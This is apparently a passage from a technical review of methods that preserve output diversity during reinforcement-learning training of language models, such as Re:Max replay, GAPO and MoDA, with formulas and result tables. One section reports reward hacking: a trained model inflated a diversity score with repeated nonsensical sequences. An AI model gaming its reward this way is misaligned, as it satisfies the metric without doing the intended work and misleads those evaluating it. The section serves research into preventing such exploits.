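A policy can't reinforce a template that no longer appears in its rollouts. Re:Max, a method from d'Aliberti and colleagues, gets around this by keeping old successes. For each training prompt, it stores one verified example of every solution mode the policy finds, up to 16. During training, it returns to these examples in turn and adds a loss:

L = −(1/|B|) Σ log π(e | x) / |e|

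Here x is the prompt, B is its set of stored examples, and |e| is the length of example e in tokens. If three stored solutions have average log-probabilities of −0.1, −0.5 and −2.4 per token, the loss is 1.0, most of it from the solution that the policy now rarely produces. The loss gives each stored solution equal weight, whether the policy found it once or a thousand times.

In the simplified model, replay pushes a stored mode's logit by the replay weight times (1/k − p), where k is the number of stored modes and p is the mode's current share. With two stored modes, one of which has fallen to a 1% share, (1/k − p) is 0.49 for that mode. The replay weight in the experiments was about 0.006, so the push is about 0.003. Ordinary training pushes the same mode by 0.01 times the error rate, which is 0.0001 if the policy is wrong 1% of the time. d'Aliberti and colleagues prove that, in this model,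 a stored mode's probability cannot fall to zero while replay continues.

They added replay to two training methods and compared each with the same method without it. The diversity measure is PCMD, the chance that two correct answers are different solutions:

| Model | Replay added to | Change in pass@8 (points) | Change in PCMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Dr. GRPO | +33.7 | +0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | MaxRL | +30.7 | +0.30 |
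| Falcon3-1B | Dr. GRPO | +44.2 | +0.27 |
| Falcon3-1B | MaxRL | +13.3 | +0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Dr. GRPO | +27.9 | +0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MaxRL | +15.4 | +0.09 |

Replay improved accuracy as well as variety, which is unusual among these remedies. The accuracy gain was partly due to the poor performance of the runs without replay. In the smallest model's runs with Dr. GRPO, only about 16% of rollout groups contained both right and wrong answers, so most groups provided no training signal. Tuning those runs narrowed the gap, but replay still raised PCMD by 0.71 and 0.47 on the two tasks with a full comparison. Training without replay for 50% longer did not help.

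Another comparison separates two effects of replay on the smallest model:

| What training rehearses | Pass@8 | PCMD |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.4% | 0.004 |
| The first solution found | 70.7% | 0.218 |
| One example of every solution found | 79.6% | 0.372 |

Rehearsing a single success per prompt produced most of the gain in accuracy and over half the gain in variety. Storing every solution added the rest. Weighting the stored solutions equally, rather than by how often they appeared, produced about 0.3 more distinct solutions per eight answers, with no clear change in accuracy.

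There is less evidence for larger models. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and one run per task, Re:Max raised average pass@8 from 45% to 79%. On the equation problems, the run without replay stopped producing any correct answers, while Re:Max reached 74%. However, almost all of its correct answers were the same solution, so replay preserved accuracy but not variety. On the ingredient problems, replay made little difference.

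d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested whether the extra solutions were useful. They took four correct answers to a problem and then changed the problem, for example by forbidding one ingredient or colour. With replay added to Dr. GRPO, the chance that at least one answer still worked was 20 percentage points higher on the colouring problems and about 10 points higher on the ingredient problems. On the equation problems it hardly changed.

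Replay added only 2.4% to training time in the runs where this was measured. It mainly requires a program that can identify which solution a correct answer represents. On ordinary mathematics tests, the checker checks only the final number, so all correct derivations count as one mode. Replay still helped Dr. GRPO on these tests, raising pass@32 on one set of competition problems from 77% to 85%, but added little to MaxRL.

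Layout may be easier to label than mathematical strategy, because a text search can recognise many templates. A team could store one correct answer per template for each prompt and replay them equally often during training, though this is untested. Storage would have to begin at the first step, while the rarer templates still appear. The team could also fill the store in advance with samples from the starting model, which would make the method similar to forward KL. However, forward KL weights each template by how often the reference model uses it, so a template with a 2% share would get 2% of the training, while equal replay would give it as much as any other template.

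### Rewarding variety within a group

Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues, in *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, reward each answer according to how common it is among its neighbours. In their method, GAPO, a valid answer earns

1 − (f − 1/L)

where f is its share of the valid answers in the group and L is the number of valid options. An invalid answer earns −1. With four options and eight valid answers that split 5, 2 and 1, the rewards are 0.625, 1 and 1.125. Even an answer that fills the whole group earns 1/L, so a valid answer always earns more than an invalid one.

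Anschel and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to pick an item from a list, such as a planet or a musical instrument, and tested them on lists from new categories. The 32-billion-parameter model came much closer to choosing every item equally often. Its answers also became more varied when it had no list to pick from. When asked 500 times to name something from a category, such as a city or a celebrity, it gave 147 different answers on average, up from 24.

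It also carried over to creative writing. Across eight tasks, the average embedding distance between answers rose from 0.20 to 0.41, and a measure of variety in wording rose from 0.54 to 0.82. For short poems, embedding distance barely moved (0.17 to 0.20) while variety in wording rose from 0.73 to 0.93, so the poems gained new words more than new content. Anschel and colleagues report no loss of accuracy on standard tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge, but they didn't measure layout.

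GAPO can reward only templates that appear in the current group of rollouts, and a group of 16 can't cover much of the variety in a problem with hundreds of solutions. When d'Aliberti and colleagues tried GAPO on ModeBench, it raised PCMD by 0.65 on the ingredient problems, more than replay did, and by 0.34 on Countdown. Averaged over all five tasks, the gain was 0.23, compared with 0.32 for Re:Max.

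### Separate modes in one model

The methods so far always make the policy's answers more varied, which is unwelcome when a question has one right answer. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes MoDA, a way to switch variety on and off. During training, the model answers each prompt six times, each time with a different line in its instructions, such as "You are role 3," and no description of the role. Each answer gets a higher reward if it differs from the other five, so the model learns to answer differently in each role. Leaving out the role line is meant to restore normal behaviour.

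The diversity reward for an answer is its embedding distance from the most similar of the other five. An answer gets this reward only if a reward model scores it above a threshold:

threshold = lowest score + α (highest score − average score)

The three scores come from five answers that the starting model gave to the same prompt. If those answers scored 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and α were 0.5, the threshold would be 3.5. An answer that scored somewhat below the starting model's average could still earn credit for being different. MoDA also rewards quality directly and penalizes excessive length, the wrong language and mentions of the role.

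For Qwen3-8B without a chain of thought, the average embedding distance on four sets of open-ended tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.42. In normal use, average accuracy on seven general tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. With a chain of thought, the distance rose more, from 0.17 to 0.70, but quality on one of the open-ended sets fell from 4.90 to 3.39, and accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 90% to 84%. In both settings, diversity hardly increased when the model proposed scientific papers.

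These measures concern meaning, so layouts can still become uniform, as an example in *Forty Shades of Blue* shows. Asked for a well-received book, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six, and five of the answers began with nearly the same sentence. After training, the six roles named six different books, but five of the answers shared a new layout, with the title first and a list of reasons after it. One example can't show how common this is, but counting templates would have caught it.

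### How a policy exploits a diversity reward

A policy can raise a diversity score, like other rewards, without doing what its designers wanted. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let several copies of a model talk to one another for hundreds of rounds with no set topic. The models' vocabulary kept growing, but the conversations stayed within a narrow range of meanings. The researchers tried 13 kinds of remedy, including training Qwen-7B with GRPO to produce more diverse output.

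That training was the only remedy that significantly increased the distance between separate conversations. But Kong and colleagues read the transcripts and found that each conversation had broken down into repeated, often nonsensical sequences. This breakdown raised the score because the sequences differed from one conversation to the next, which put their embeddings far apart. Within each conversation, the model reused a small vocabulary and explored no more ideas than before.

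*Forty Shades of Blue* reports a similar failure. A version trained only on the diversity reward had the highest diversity, but its accuracy collapsed when the role lines were used. Adding the quality and diversity scores together was also unreliable, because high weights on diversity reduced accuracy too.

A reward for varied layout could be exploited in the same way. If a text search assigned the labels, the policy could earn the reward by adding a stray heading or an empty code block. Safer designs reward variety only in answers that pass a check, as MoDA does with its threshold and Re:Max does by storing only verified answers. These designs are only as reliable as the check, so someone still has to read samples.

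### Cheaper measures

The simplest remedy is to save checkpoints and use an earlier one. In the overtraining study by Chen and colleagues, stopping much earlier would have kept pass@256 higher with almost no loss of accuracy. The trade-off was even better in some of the 7-billion-parameter runs without replay by d'Aliberti and colleagues. On the colouring problems, pass@8 fell from about 70% at update 576 to 39% at update 960. For layout, however, the right checkpoint may come very early. In *Echo Chamber*, one format took over during the first epoch, when accuracy also improved most, so going back far enough to recover the other formats would give up much of that improvement.

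A higher sampling temperature costs nothing to try, but its effects vary widely. d'Aliberti and colleagues tested three commercial models on ModeBench, with eight answers per problem:

| Model | Temperature | Accuracy | Different correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning off | 0 → 2 | 62.1% → 55.9% | 0.67 → 1.15 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1 → 1.5 | 98.7% → 96.4% | 1.61 → 1.66 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 → 1.5 | 96.6% → 21.3% | 1.93 → 0.98 |

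GPT-5.6 Sol gained about half a solution per problem. Kimi K3 lost one, largely because most of its answers hit the length limit. For the study's own small models trained with Dr. GRPO, no temperature between 0.5 and 2 raised PCMD above 0.021 on any task where it could be measured, but replay at the ordinary temperature reached 0.56 on the colouring problems.

Raising the temperature can also increase variety in wording while reducing variety in meaning. When Kong and colleagues raised it from 0 to 2, the Phi-4 model's vocabulary grew about 36-fold, but the semantic distance between its conversations fell from 0.45 to 0.02. A setting of 2 is extreme, and more moderate values had less consistent effects.

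Combining answers from different models is more dependable. d'Aliberti and colleagues took four answers from each of two commercial models and compared them with eight answers from either model alone. In all 21 pairs, the mixture contained 0.12 to 0.27 more distinct solutions per problem than the average of the two models. It beat the more varied model in only 10 pairs, so a team that already uses the most varied model may gain nothing. The models also have to answer independently. When Kong and colleagues put different models into one conversation, the answers did not reliably become more varied in meaning.

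Users can also request variety directly in the prompt. In verbalized sampling, a 2025 method that *Forty Shades of Blue* lists among its alternatives, the user asks the model to write a range of possible answers with their probabilities. Putting several answers in one response could help because the model can see what it has already written and avoid repeating it. The answers may still share a layout, since the model writes them as items in a single list.

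Tests of related prompts suggest caution. For comparison, *Forty Shades of Blue* tested a different prompting method in which the model first writes a random string and uses it to guide its answer. The average embedding distance rose from 0.17 to 0.23, a much smaller increase than with MoDA, and quality on one set of tasks dropped from 4.90 to 0.46. Kong and colleagues found that an explicit instruction to be diverse did not reliably broaden their conversations.

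If the goal is varied layout and the model still follows requests for a particular layout, software can choose one at random for each prompt and add an instruction to use it. This requires no training, and a text search can check whether the response followed the instruction. However, it doesn't teach the model which layout suits which question, and some formats affect content, as JSON did in Parikh's experiments.

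### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | What recovered or survived | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL on solved questions | Losing a template costs little under reverse KL | Layout, in the test with five SQL styles; pass@k on other tasks, fully or in part | One prepared model for layout; several models for pass@k |
| Higher reverse KL coefficient | Drift from the starting model | Some layouts in one PPO run; solutions where the starting model was varied | Mixed: it failed under GRPO in *Echo Chamber* and can block learning |
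| Inverse probability scaling | Common outcomes get more reinforcement | Outcomes in a toy grid, puzzles and molecule design | Clear in the toy grid; untested for layout |
| Entropy bonus | Falling uncertainty | Mainly wording | Weak as a remedy for lost structure |
| Re:Max | Rare solutions stop appearing in rollouts | Solutions, along with accuracy | Strong up to 3 billion parameters when a program can identify solutions; untested for layout |
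| GAPO | Common answers crowd out rare ones | Choice of answer, wording and some meaning | Good for short answers; untested for layout |
| Mode-conditioned training (MoDA) | One default answer for every user | Meaning | Good on most open-ended tasks tested; untested for layout |
| Diversity reward without a quality check | Lack of any reward for variety | Only the diversity score | Failed in two studies |
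| Reward-variance filtering | Prompts with almost no signal | Dependence of reasoning on the prompt | Good for success in agent tasks; untested for layout |
| Earlier checkpoint | Training for too long | Pass@k | Good for pass@k; may come too late for layout |
| Higher temperature | Concentrated probabilities | Wording, and a few more solutions in some models | Inconsistent, sometimes with a large loss of accuracy |
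| Mixing models | Each model has its own habits | Solutions | Small gains over the average of the two models in all 21 pairs |
| Prompts that ask for variety | Each answer ignores the others | Some meaning | Weak, with a risk to quality |
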